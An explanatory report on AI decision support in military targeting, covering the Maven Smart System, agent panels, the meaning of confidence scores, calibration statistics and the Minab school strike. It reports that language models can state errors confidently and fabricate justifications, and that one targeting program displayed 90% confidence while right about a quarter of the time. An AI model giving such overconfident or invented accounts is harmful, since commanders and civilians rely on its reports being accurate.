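# Uncertainty reporting and human judgement in AI-supported military targeting

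## From sensor data to a commander's decision

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack and how to attack it. An AI decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations that a human may accept or reject. In targeting, the system searches drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and other records, and might suggest that a particular building is an enemy command post. A commander then decides whether to strike it.

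The recommendation may carry a confidence score, the system's numerical estimate of how likely it is to be right. The software may give a different answer when run again, and several AI programs may agree or disagree about the same building. Each of these seems to help show whether the recommendation is right. How much it actually helps is mostly a statistical question, though commanders also have legal duties in cases of doubt.

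*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Ukraine has adopted a system called Delta, that Israel has adopted two called Gospel and Lavender, and that China is experimenting with its own. It lists six functions of such software: taking in data, generating findings for each user, letting users build their own displays, automating some of the steps that carry out a decision, sharing its store of knowledge, and connecting to other military systems. The second function produces the recommendations, which can be no better than the data the software takes in. Officials and contractors have shown enough of the main American system, the Maven Smart System, for outsiders to follow the process step by step.

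### The steps

A US Joint Chiefs of Staff guide for students divides targeting into six phases: setting objectives, developing and prioritising targets, analysing capabilities, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. A recommendation to strike a given building arises in the second phase. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) breaks the process into smaller steps, drawn from US Army exercises. Soldiers find potential targets, identify and locate them, filter them down to the lawful and valid ones, prioritise these, assign them to firing units and fire.

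The process starts with drones, satellites, radars and listening equipment, which record far more than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

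Fusion means lining these records up, so that a radar return, an intercepted call and a photograph of the same street appear together on one map. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, recalled that his people used to spend about 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. By 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

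The images are then searched by a computer-vision model, a program that has learned from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote. It labels the objects it detects ("truck", "radar") and gives their positions in the image. In Maven, a yellow box marks each detected object on the user's screen, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the label, which can be wrong. Soldiers told Probasco's team that shifting weather once made a detection algorithm perform worse, and that they had to go back to the developers to improve it.

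Before a building marked in an image can become a target, someone has to make the case that it serves the enemy in a particular way and that striking it would further the commander's objectives. Putting a candidate forward on those grounds is called nomination. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, developing and nominating targets in a planned air campaign takes about 24 hours of a 72-hour cycle and produces a ranked list. Staff have done most of this in spreadsheets and slides, which they struggle to keep consistent with one another. Three or four days can pass between the guidance from higher headquarters and the strike, which is long enough for the people inside a building to change. There is a quicker procedure for targets that turn up unexpectedly, but it can handle only a few.

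In the review that follows, analysts re-examine the evidence, military lawyers advise on whether an attack would be lawful, and staff estimate the harm to nearby civilians. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, work through an illustrative case in which new intelligence shows that a target is about to move and the only available munition has a larger blast radius than the one first planned. The software supplies a revised damage estimate, but the commander, with a military lawyer and the targeting staff, has to weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians and decide how much danger is acceptable.

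The commander then approves or declines the strike. Once a human has approved it, Maven can automatically send the target's details and the firing orders to artillery units.

### Maven in late 2026

Project Maven began in 2017, and much of its early promise lay in detection (the yellow boxes). The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is now used in almost every step before and after the approval. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply status among the data the system combines. A user can select a detected object, see which aircraft or guns are within reach, and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. A recommendation algorithm ranks the options. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's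 chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

Large language models, which take in and produce text, are the newer addition. They let analysts ask the system questions in ordinary English. A former technology chief of the Maven programme said they can also process thousands of computer-vision detections, pick out patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. This moves AI output from "there is a vehicle here" towards "this is probably a headquarters", which is much harder to check against a picture.

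*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official's figures of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Every combatant command, the top level of US operational headquarters, had licences by early in the year, and since 1 October the Marine Corps has extended accounts to authorised personnel at all levels of the commands it covers. Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

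In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also warns that the pace is eroding the ability to cross-check. These figures measure speed and volume. They do not show how often a recommendation was right, which a commander looking at one building needs to know first.

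### Why several agents may stand behind one recommendation

An agent is a language model given a role, tools and a task. The tools might be a search of an intelligence database or access to a map, and the task might be to watch one area for signs of a headquarters. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* describes agents more simply as software that performs tasks on a user's behalf, such as running a scheduled search. The same model can serve as two agents if it has one set of instructions to look for military activity and another to look for civilians.

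Maven already provides users with such assistants through a tool called Maven Agent Studio. The Pentagon wants to go further with a project called Agent Network. In a January strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense, defined the project's scope as decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, the department announced the launch on 25 June, with the regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners. Contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, whose software coordinates agents.

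The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". It also states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But software has already assembled each option they receive, perhaps from the work of many agents.

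It is practical to use several agents because intelligence comes in different forms. One agent can handle intercepted calls, another satellite images and a third social media posts. In the illustrative case from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, agents combine these three kinds of source into a ranked target list, and each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. Agents can also work in sequence. Palantir has demonstrated a set-up in which a separate AI system detects objects, Maven takes in the detections, and an agent answers questions about them. If the detector mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, every agent that relies on its detections starts from that error.

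Another arrangement, a panel, puts the same question to several agents and compares their answers. Counting votes makes sense only in this arrangement. The department's announcement mentions scanning and presenting options but not voting, so it gives no reason to assume that Agent Network works this way. But a panel is an obvious thing to build once agents are cheap to run, and a staff officer can create one unintentionally by asking three assistants about the same building.

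The agents on such a panel may not differ much. According to CSIS, Anthropic's models had supplied all of Maven's language-model functions up to the time of its analysis in mid-2026. Agents built on those functions would therefore have shared a supplier and quite possibly a model. By then the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over the terms of use and had reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google for its classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has promised that the department will never again depend on a single model. Panels of substantially different models are therefore becoming possible, but a commander who sees only "four of five agents agree" cannot tell how different the agents' models are.

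A defence intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. An agent's written reasons need checking as much as its conclusion does. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's work, warns that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

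### Two kinds of error

A system that classifies buildings as command posts or not can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a building, such as a home or a clinic, that the system wrongly flags as a command post. A false negative is a real command post that the system misses.

Suppose a system examines 100 buildings, of which 10 are command posts, and flags 12. Eight of the flagged buildings are command posts, and the other four are false positives. The system misses two command posts, which are false negatives, and correctly leaves the remaining 86 buildings unflagged. It is therefore right about 94 of the 100 buildings, but a third of the buildings it flagged are not command posts.

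Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. An operator who sets the system to show only its highest-scoring detections will usually see fewer false positives but have more false negatives. Acting on a false positive can kill people who had no part in the fighting, while a false negative leaves an enemy headquarters operating, and soldiers or civilians elsewhere may die as a result.

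People also have more chances to catch false positives than false negatives. Analysts, lawyers and the commander review the system's recommendations, and any of them can stop a false positive. Nobody reviews a building the system didn't flag unless another source draws attention to it. A unit that keeps careful records of the recommendations can therefore learn a good deal about the system's false positives but almost nothing about its false negatives.

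### The example building

In an invented case, a decision-support system recommends a building as an enemy command post and shows a score of 0.87 beside it. The model recommends the building in nine of ten runs on the same data. Five AI agents have also assessed it. Four support the recommendation, all relying on the same satellite image. The fifth objects, citing a newer report that families have moved in. The screen does not show what the 0.87 is a probability of, or whether the five agents run on one model or several.

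The three figures come from different operations: a model attached a score of 87 per cent to an output, repeated runs of a model gave 90 per cent, and a count of agents gave 80 per cent. Because the figures are close together, a hurried reader could mistake them for three measurements of the same quantity. The figures alone do not show whether any of them is the chance that the building is a command post. Even the score can be read that way only if about 87 in 100 of all outputs scored 0.87 prove right.

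The fifth agent's objection is also ambiguous. The building may never have been a command post, or the enemy may have used it and left before families moved in. Or the command post may still be there with families living above it, in which case the recommendation identifies the building correctly but a strike could kill the families. If the families arrived after the satellite passed over, the four agents in the majority cannot help to choose among these possibilities, because their one image would not show them. The newer report could be mistaken, or the enemy could have planted it.

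The commander has the score, the results of the ten runs, and the outputs of the five agents, one of which disagrees with the other four. What can the commander infer from each of these about whether the building is a command post and who is inside it now?

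## What a confidence score refers to

The 0.87 beside the example building looks like a probability, but a probability has to be the probability of something, and the screen does not show what. It could refer to the vehicles parked outside, to the building, or to the recommendation as a whole. A decision to strike rests on at least four separate claims:

1. This object is of a certain type (the vehicles outside are military trucks).
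2. This place has a military use (the building is a command post).
3. This is still true now.
4. Attacking it is the right course.

A system can be reliable about trucks and poor at everything else on the list.

### What developers can test

Developers train and test image classifiers to identify types of object. They collect thousands of images, have people label them, train the model on most of them, and then count how often it labels the rest correctly. They can therefore compare a score of 0.95 for "military truck" with a record of right and wrong answers. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, points out that operators may be unsure at the time whether a machine has identified an enemy vehicle correctly, but they can in principle check later and retrain the model if it was wrong.

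The record applies only to conditions like those of the test. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. The model might not do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is very different. This difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it is used on is called distribution shift. Operators cannot always see when performance has dropped.

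The military use of a building is harder to test because it may not be visible. An army that wants its headquarters to survive will try to make it look like an ordinary house. To label test images "command post" or "not a command post", developers need other evidence, such as captured documents or a search of the site. Such evidence exists for few buildings, mostly those that somebody has already found. A model that learned from them might recognise badly hidden command posts and miss well-hidden ones.

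Images also go out of date. A test compares the model's answer with a label that describes the building on the day of the photograph, so it cannot measure what happened to the building afterwards. Even a perfect classifier working from last month's image can only classify the building as it was then.

There is no ground-truth label for the claim that attacking is the right course. Whether it is right depends on what the strike would achieve, whom it would hurt, what else the commander could do and whether the attack would be lawful. Some of these questions call for predictions, and Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few models of how battles unfold, other than physics-based ones, have been adequately validated. Others call for judgements about how much danger to accept. The outcome of an attack does not show whether it was the right choice either. Pfaff argues that a plan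 can fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation.

Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can bring closer, while a mystery has no objectively correct solution. Whether the example building is a command post today is a hard puzzle, but whether to attack it is closer to a mystery.

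A developer could still train a model to score proposed attacks, for instance by giving it thousands of past proposals and the commanders' decisions on them. Its score would then estimate how likely a commander is to approve. If past commanders had approved too readily, the model would learn to give high scores to attacks they should have refused.

### Where the number comes from

Three quite different procedures can put 0.87 on a screen.

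In an image classifier, the number usually comes from the last layer of the model. For each label on its list, the model calculates a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the raw scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the value for label i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

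where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Suppose the raw scores are 3 for "military truck", 1 for "civilian truck" and −1 for "bus". The exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 23.17. Dividing each by the total gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, with a little rounding.

The results add up to 1 whatever is in the picture, so a fire engine can still receive a confident-looking label if "fire engine" is not on the list. The size of the top score also depends on the scale of the raw scores. Doubling all three raises the value for "military truck" from 0.87 to 0.98 without changing the order of the labels. Testing is needed to find out which value is nearer the truth, because the softmax function can produce either.

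A language model can include a percentage in its answer. It generates text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before, and it generates the "87" in "I am 87 per cent confident" in the same way as the rest of the sentence. The figure need not be based on a count of how often similar buildings turned out to be command posts. Software can also read the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its next word, which may differ from the percentage the model writes. Both numbers depend on the question. Whether a building is a command post and whether it is a good target are different questions, but the model may answer "87 per cent" to each.

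The last procedure is a weighted index, in which people write rules that award points. In an invented index for finding command posts, a building gets 30 points for antennas, 25 for military vehicles, 20 for guards, 12 for intercepted calls nearby and 13 for air defences. A building with everything except air defences gets 87 out of 100, which a designer might display as 0.87. The score could help people decide which buildings to look at first, since those with more points may well be command posts more often. But somebody chose the weights, so 0.87 need not mean an 87% chance that the building is a command post. The index can also count the same evidence twice. If guards always arrive with the vehicles, seeing both is little more evidence than seeing one, yet the building gets 45 points instead of 25.

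### Doubt that more data would reduce

Some uncertainty is irreducible, meaning that it remains however much data one collects. An observer who tosses a fair coin often enough can become highly certain that heads comes up half the time, but still cannot predict the next toss. Probasco and colleagues use this example to answer a Russian statement that AI could eliminate uncertainty from the assessment of a military situation.

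If a coin is known to be fair, the probability of heads is 0.5, and more tosses would not change it. If a coin may be weighted in an unknown direction, the reasonable probability before the first toss is also 0.5, but a few dozen tosses could change it a lot. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data would reduce it and aleatoric if more data would not.

Much of the uncertainty about the example building is reducible. A sharper image could show whether the vehicles are military. An intercepted call might reveal whether officers were commanding troops from the building last week, and a drone could check whether families live there today. More information cannot fully settle whether those families will be at home when a missile arrives tomorrow evening. Long observation might show that they are in on eight evenings out of ten, but tomorrow depends on things that have not happened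 yet, including decisions the families have not made. The commander can deal with reducible uncertainty by collecting more information, if there is time. If the uncertainty is irreducible, the commander can change the hour or the weapon, accept the risk, or leave the building alone.

The extra data also has to be relevant to the doubtful claim. Ten more satellite images from the week before the families arrived could establish what the vehicles were, but not who is inside now. A system could show a score of 0.70 because its image is blurred or because the enemy moves in and out unpredictably, and the score alone does not distinguish between the two.

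### The chain for the example building

Suppose the case for the example building consists of three steps, each with its own probability. The vehicles are military with a probability of 0.95. If they are, the building was a command post at the time of the image with a probability of 0.80. If it was, it is still in use as one with a probability of 0.90. The probability that all three hold is

P(vehicles) × P(post given vehicles) × P(in use given vehicles and post) = 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.684

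or about 0.68. Imagine 100 buildings with the same evidence. In 5 cases the vehicles are not military after all. Of the remaining 95 buildings, 19 were never command posts, which leaves 76. The enemy has since left about 8 of those, so that about 68 are command posts in use. No step looks weak on its own, yet nearly a third of the buildings would be the wrong ones to strike.

Strictly, this is the chance that the whole argument holds. The building might be a command post even if the vehicles are civilian. If one in ten buildings with civilian vehicles were a command post, and the same 0.90 applied to continued use, this possibility would add 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.90, or less than half a percentage point.

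The 0.87 on the commander's screen does not match the probability of any of the three steps, so it must come from some other calculation. The probability of a working command post depends on what the score refers to. If it replaces the 0.95 for the vehicles, that probability is 0.87 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.63. If it refers to the building at the time of the image, the probability is 0.87 × 0.90, or 0.78. If it already covers the building's present use, the probability is 0.87. Even if the score is perfectly accurate for whatever it refers to, the error rate could therefore range from 13 to 37 in 100.

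Multiplication gives the right answer only if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps are correct. Mistakes are easy to make when different teams or programs supply the numbers. An analyst who says there is a 0.80 chance that the building is a command post may already have allowed for the possibility that the vehicles are civilian. In that case, multiplying by 0.95 counts that doubt twice, and the correct result is 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72. The opposite mistake is to ignore the vehicles. If 10 in 100 buildings in the district are command posts, a program that uses 0.10 for the middle step produces a result below 0.09, because it leaves out the evidence for suspecting this particular building.

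If all three numbers are overall probabilities, not conditional ones, they do not determine the probability that all three claims hold. It could be as low as 0.65, if no two claims ever fail together (the chances of failure, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10, add up to 0.35), or as high as 0.80, the probability of the weakest claim, if the failures overlap as much as possible. Overlap is plausible where the claims share a source. For example, if someone has attached the wrong coordinates to an image, every conclusion about the building drawn from it is unreliable.

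A larger error can come from leaving out relevant information about the specific target. The 0.90 for continued use might be an average for all enemy command posts over a month, but the commander knows that a newer report places families in this one. If analysts who took the report into account lowered the figure to 0.50, the result would fall from 0.68 to 0.38. A program that never received the report would calculate correctly and still show 0.68.

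These probabilities do not establish that attacking is right. Even if the building is certain to be a command post, the families may be upstairs, and their presence is a separate fact that needs its own evidence. Multiplying 0.68 by a fourth number would not give the probability that the commander should strike.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission recorded 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts are higher. KEYT, a Californian television station, cites Iranian state media's figures of 168 children and 14 adults killed.

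The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images analysed by Amnesty International, which show that a wall appeared between the school and the base at some point from 2013 to 2016. The New York Times (2026) found the same dates in its own study of the images. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times. The base was still next door, and Amnesty International found that guided weapons hit the school and 12 structures in the base.

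Preliminary findings of a US military inquiry, which reached the press in March, attributed the strike to old data. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that US Central Command relied on target coordinates drawn from outdated information it had received. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a later summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry, and the images in use were seven years old.

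The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report, the mission found no evidence that the school had been used for military purposes and reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It held that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the building's use went beyond negligence to recklessness. The mission cannot impose a penalty, and it had to infer what US officers knew because the Pentagon has not published its findings. But according to both the mission and the leaked US findings, someone should have checked the building again and did not.

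The record correctly described the building's past use but not its current use. A model working from the old images and the database entry could have given "military facility" a high score, and that score might have been correct for the date of the images. The step about continued use should account for the age of the data. If, for illustration, one military building in 20 changes its use each year, the chance that a building has kept its use for seven years is 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 0.70. Replacing the 0.90 in the example building's chain with 0.70 would lower the result from 0.68 to 0.53. A program can make this adjustment only if it receives the date of each record.

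The doubt about the school was also reducible. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. This information was public and in the analyst's note, but it was not in the data that the targeting staff used, so running better software on the same data would not have revealed it. Some targeting experts favour automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. Because these checks would add a source, they might have caught this error.

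Accounts of AI's part in the strike conflict. Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blamed human analysts. They said that the base was a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance from a list built up over decades, and that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. An October Bloomberg report, as described by EconoTimes, gave AI a larger role. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that the Maven Smart System then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

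Both accounts rest on anonymous sources and trace the error to records that people maintained, but they differ on whether software passed it on. Bloomberg's account is later and draws on people closer to the inquiry, which is some reason to prefer it, but Bloomberg does not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that AI systems in the war had largely performed their tasks as programmed. That could also be true of Maven at Minab, because a program that ranks targets from a database will rank a school as a naval base if the database lists it as one.

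Albergotti could not establish whether anyone requested a computer comparison of satellite images before the strike. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, although one former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign. Reuters' account of the UN report mentions intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but it is unclear how this fits with choosing a fixed target from an old list. KEYT reported that the inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April and that officials then wanted to look further into failures going back years. By late October the Pentagon had still not published the findings. Outsiders therefore do not know whether Maven attached a confidence score to the school or, if it did, which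 claim the score referred to.

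## When a confidence score is calibrated

Once a developer has settled which claim a score refers to, the next step is to compare the scores with the facts. Suppose the 0.87 refers to the claim that the example building was a command post when the satellite passed over. The claim is either true or false, so this building alone cannot show whether 0.87 was the right number. A large group of buildings with the same score can. If about 87 in 100 of them prove to be command posts, and the same match holds at every other score, the scores are calibrated. In symbols,

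P(claim is true | score = s) = s

for every score s that the system gives, where the vertical bar means "given that". Calibration is a property of scores over a set of cases, and a system can have it on one set and lose it on another.

### Comparing scores with hit rates

To check calibration, testers need cases whose true answers they know. They sort the cases into bins, or groups with similar scores, and work out the hit rate in each bin, which is the share of cases where the claim was true. In an invented test, a system examines 1,000 buildings, 300 of them command posts, and gives only three different scores:

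| Score | Buildings | Command posts | Hit rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 500 | 50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 250 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.87 | 250 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The low scores are right, but the high ones are too high. The expected calibration error sums this up as the average gap between score and hit rate, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.09

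Most real systems give many different scores, so the testers have to choose the boundaries between bins. Suppose half the cases in a bin have a score of 0.95 and a hit rate of 0.85, and the other half have a score of 0.85 and a hit rate of 0.95. The average score and the average hit rate are both 0.90, so the bin shows no error even though each half is off by 0.10. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of language models, that the measure is sensitive to the number of bins. They prefer the Brier score, which doesn't use bins.

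The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A building scored 0.87 adds (0.87 − 1)², or about 0.02, if it is a command post and 0.87², or about 0.76, if it is not, so confident mistakes add the most. A perfect Brier score is 0, and the invented system gets 0.186. A forecaster minimises their expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

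When all the cases in a bin have the same score, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between score and hit rate, so a lower figure is better, despite the name. Here it is 0.25 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.27², or 0.021. Resolution measures how far the hit rates in the bins lie from the overall rate of 0.30, and higher is better. Here it is 0.50 × 0.20² + 0.25 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.30², or 0.045. Uncertainty is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.210, and depends only on how common command posts are. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.021 − 0.045 + 0.210 = 0.186.

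### Calibration is not discrimination

A program could give each of the 1,000 buildings a score of 0.30 without looking at any images. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 30 per cent of the buildings are command posts, but they would not help a commander tell one building from another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models, noting that a constant score equal to the overall accuracy has an expected calibration error of zero.

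This program lacks discrimination, the ability to give true targets higher scores than other buildings. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The constant 0.30 has a reliability term of zero, the best possible value, but its resolution is also zero, so its Brier score is 0.210. The overconfident system has a better (lower) score of 0.186 because its scores help separate true targets from other buildings.

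The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen command post has a higher score than a randomly chosen other building, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The invented system gets 0.77, and the constant score gets 0.5. Dividing every score by ten would not change the AUROC, although every score would then be far too low. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) states that ranking statistics of this kind do not establish calibration. Calculating an AUROC also requires records of both command posts and other buildings, so an armed force that has records only of confirmed command posts cannot do it.

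Discrimination, the ability to score correct identifications above incorrect ones, is enough for choosing which ten buildings a drone should look at first. But a commander weighing the chance of error against the harm a strike would do needs the score to match the actual probability that the identification is correct.

### Recalibration

Overconfident scores are often easy to correct. In the invented test, the developer could replace 0.87 with 0.60 and 0.50 with 0.40, the hit rates for those scores. The Brier score would fall to 0.165, but the AUROC would stay at 0.77 because recalibration would not change the order of the buildings. The system would be no better at telling a command post from a school.

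The developer then has to test the new scores on other buildings. The scores would look perfect on the original 1,000 whatever the system's quality, because the developer copied them from those results. Developers therefore hold out some labelled cases from training, use some to adjust the scores and keep the rest for a final check.

When a system produces many different scores, developers usually correct them with a fitted curve instead of a table. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) examines an image classifier that estimates whether a picture contains a vehicle. The classifier's scores were too close to zero and one, and a formula with two adjustable numbers, a shift and a scale, pulled them towards the middle. One possible setting takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.98, or odds of 49 to 1, then becomes odds of 7 to 1, or a score of about 0.88.

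Recalibration methods can fail when labelled data are scarce, as they often are for military equipment. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses 3,671 military radar images as a representative dataset and reports that two established recalibration methods improved the confidence scores little or made them worse.

Recalibrated scores can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group. Suppose 1,000 buildings have a score of 0.87, and 870 of them are command posts. Of the 900 in the countryside, 810 are command posts, a hit rate of 0.90. Of the 100 in cities, only 60 are, a hit rate of 0.60. The scores pass the test overall, but 0.87 is far too high for a building in a city. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), a record of a workshop for the US Army, describes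 the same weakness in conformal prediction, which replaces the single label with a list, such as "command post, clinic or warehouse". The method uses held-out cases to make the list long enough to include the true label 95 per cent of the time. Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania told the workshop that the list could miss the true label for every case in a group without breaking that guarantee, if the group made up less than 5 per cent of all cases. Developers can calibrate each group separately, but only if each has enough test cases.

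### How precise a test can be

Suppose a developer has 100 test buildings with a score of 0.87, and exactly 87 prove to be command posts. That looks like perfect calibration, but another 100 buildings would probably give a slightly different count. The usual formula for the 95 per cent interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is

0.87 ± 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 100) = 0.87 ± 0.066

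The true rate could plausibly be from about 80 to 94 per cent. At the lower end, one building in five would be the wrong one, and at the upper end about one in 16. Halving this range takes four times as many cases, and narrowing it to one percentage point either way takes about 4,300. The cases must be separate, and a hundred photographs of the same five headquarters are closer to five cases than to a hundred, because the model tends to get all the pictures of one building right or all of them wrong.

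This limit applies to every score a system displays. Showing 0.87 rather than "about 0.9" implies a precision that few armed forces could support with cases from a real war.

### When true targets are rarer than in the test

Developers often test on roughly equal numbers of targets and other objects, because a model needs enough examples of each. In a real city, targets such as command posts are rare. This difference in the base rate can make a calibrated score very misleading, even if the software works exactly as it did in the test.

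Suppose the test set contains 1,000 command posts and 1,000 other buildings. The system gives a score of 0.87 to 87 of the command posts and 13 of the others. The score is calibrated, because 87 of the 100 buildings with that score are command posts. The armed force then uses the system on 20,000 buildings in a district where 5 per cent, or 1,000, are command posts. If the system scores each kind of building as it did before, 87 command posts again score 0.87, but so do 247 of the 19,000 other buildings (13 in every 1,000). Only 26 per cent of the buildings scored 0.87, or 87 of 334, are now command posts.

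Bayes' rule gives the result directly. It works with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a command post gets this score than another building does. In the test, the odds were 1 before the score and 0.87 / 0.13, or 6.69, after it, so the likelihood ratio is 6.69. In the district, the odds before the score are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 6.69 gives odds of 0.352, which is a probability of 0.352 / 1.352, or 0.26.

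The calculation assumes that the likelihoods have not changed: command posts still get the score 87 times in 1,000, and other buildings 13 times in 1,000. If so, a program can make the correction automatically once somebody supplies the base rate, but in wartime nobody knows it exactly. With a base rate of 2 per cent the corrected figure is 0.12, and with 10 per cent it is 0.43. The rate also depends on how buildings reach the system. If analysts submit only buildings that already look suspicious, a larger share of them will be command posts than in the district as a whole. For the example building, the commander would need to know whether the software picked it out of a whole city or assessed it because an informant had named it.

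### Distribution shift and deception

The assumption about likelihoods often fails too. The camera angle changes, snow covers the vehicles, or the enemy moves its staff from villas to basements. The images then differ from those used to test the system, and the old relation between score and hit rate no longer applies.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) measured how well calibration carries over to new data in a simple task, reading digits. The researchers calibrated a model on two collections of digit images and then tested it on a third, and the expected calibration error rose from about 1.5 percentage points to about 16. The third collection showed the same ten digits, drawn or photographed differently, whereas a headquarters can vary in appearance in more ways than a digit can.

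Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021) reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. An experimental target-recognition program first worked with slanting views from a sensor searching for a single surface-to-surface missile. It was then given data from another sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence indicated 90 per cent accuracy. He blamed the training data.

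If the 90 per cent was the program's average score, the gap was 65 points. The evidence is one general's spoken summary. The report does not give the number of images, the individual scores or the accuracy before the change. Air Force Times later described the 25 per cent as accuracy in real conditions, but the original account describes an experiment. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the result does not show which caused the failure. It is good evidence that a large failure of this kind can happen, but it is little help in estimating the error rate of any system in use in 2026.

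The program's scores gave no warning. They stayed high while its accuracy collapsed, so an operator watching only the scores would have noticed nothing.

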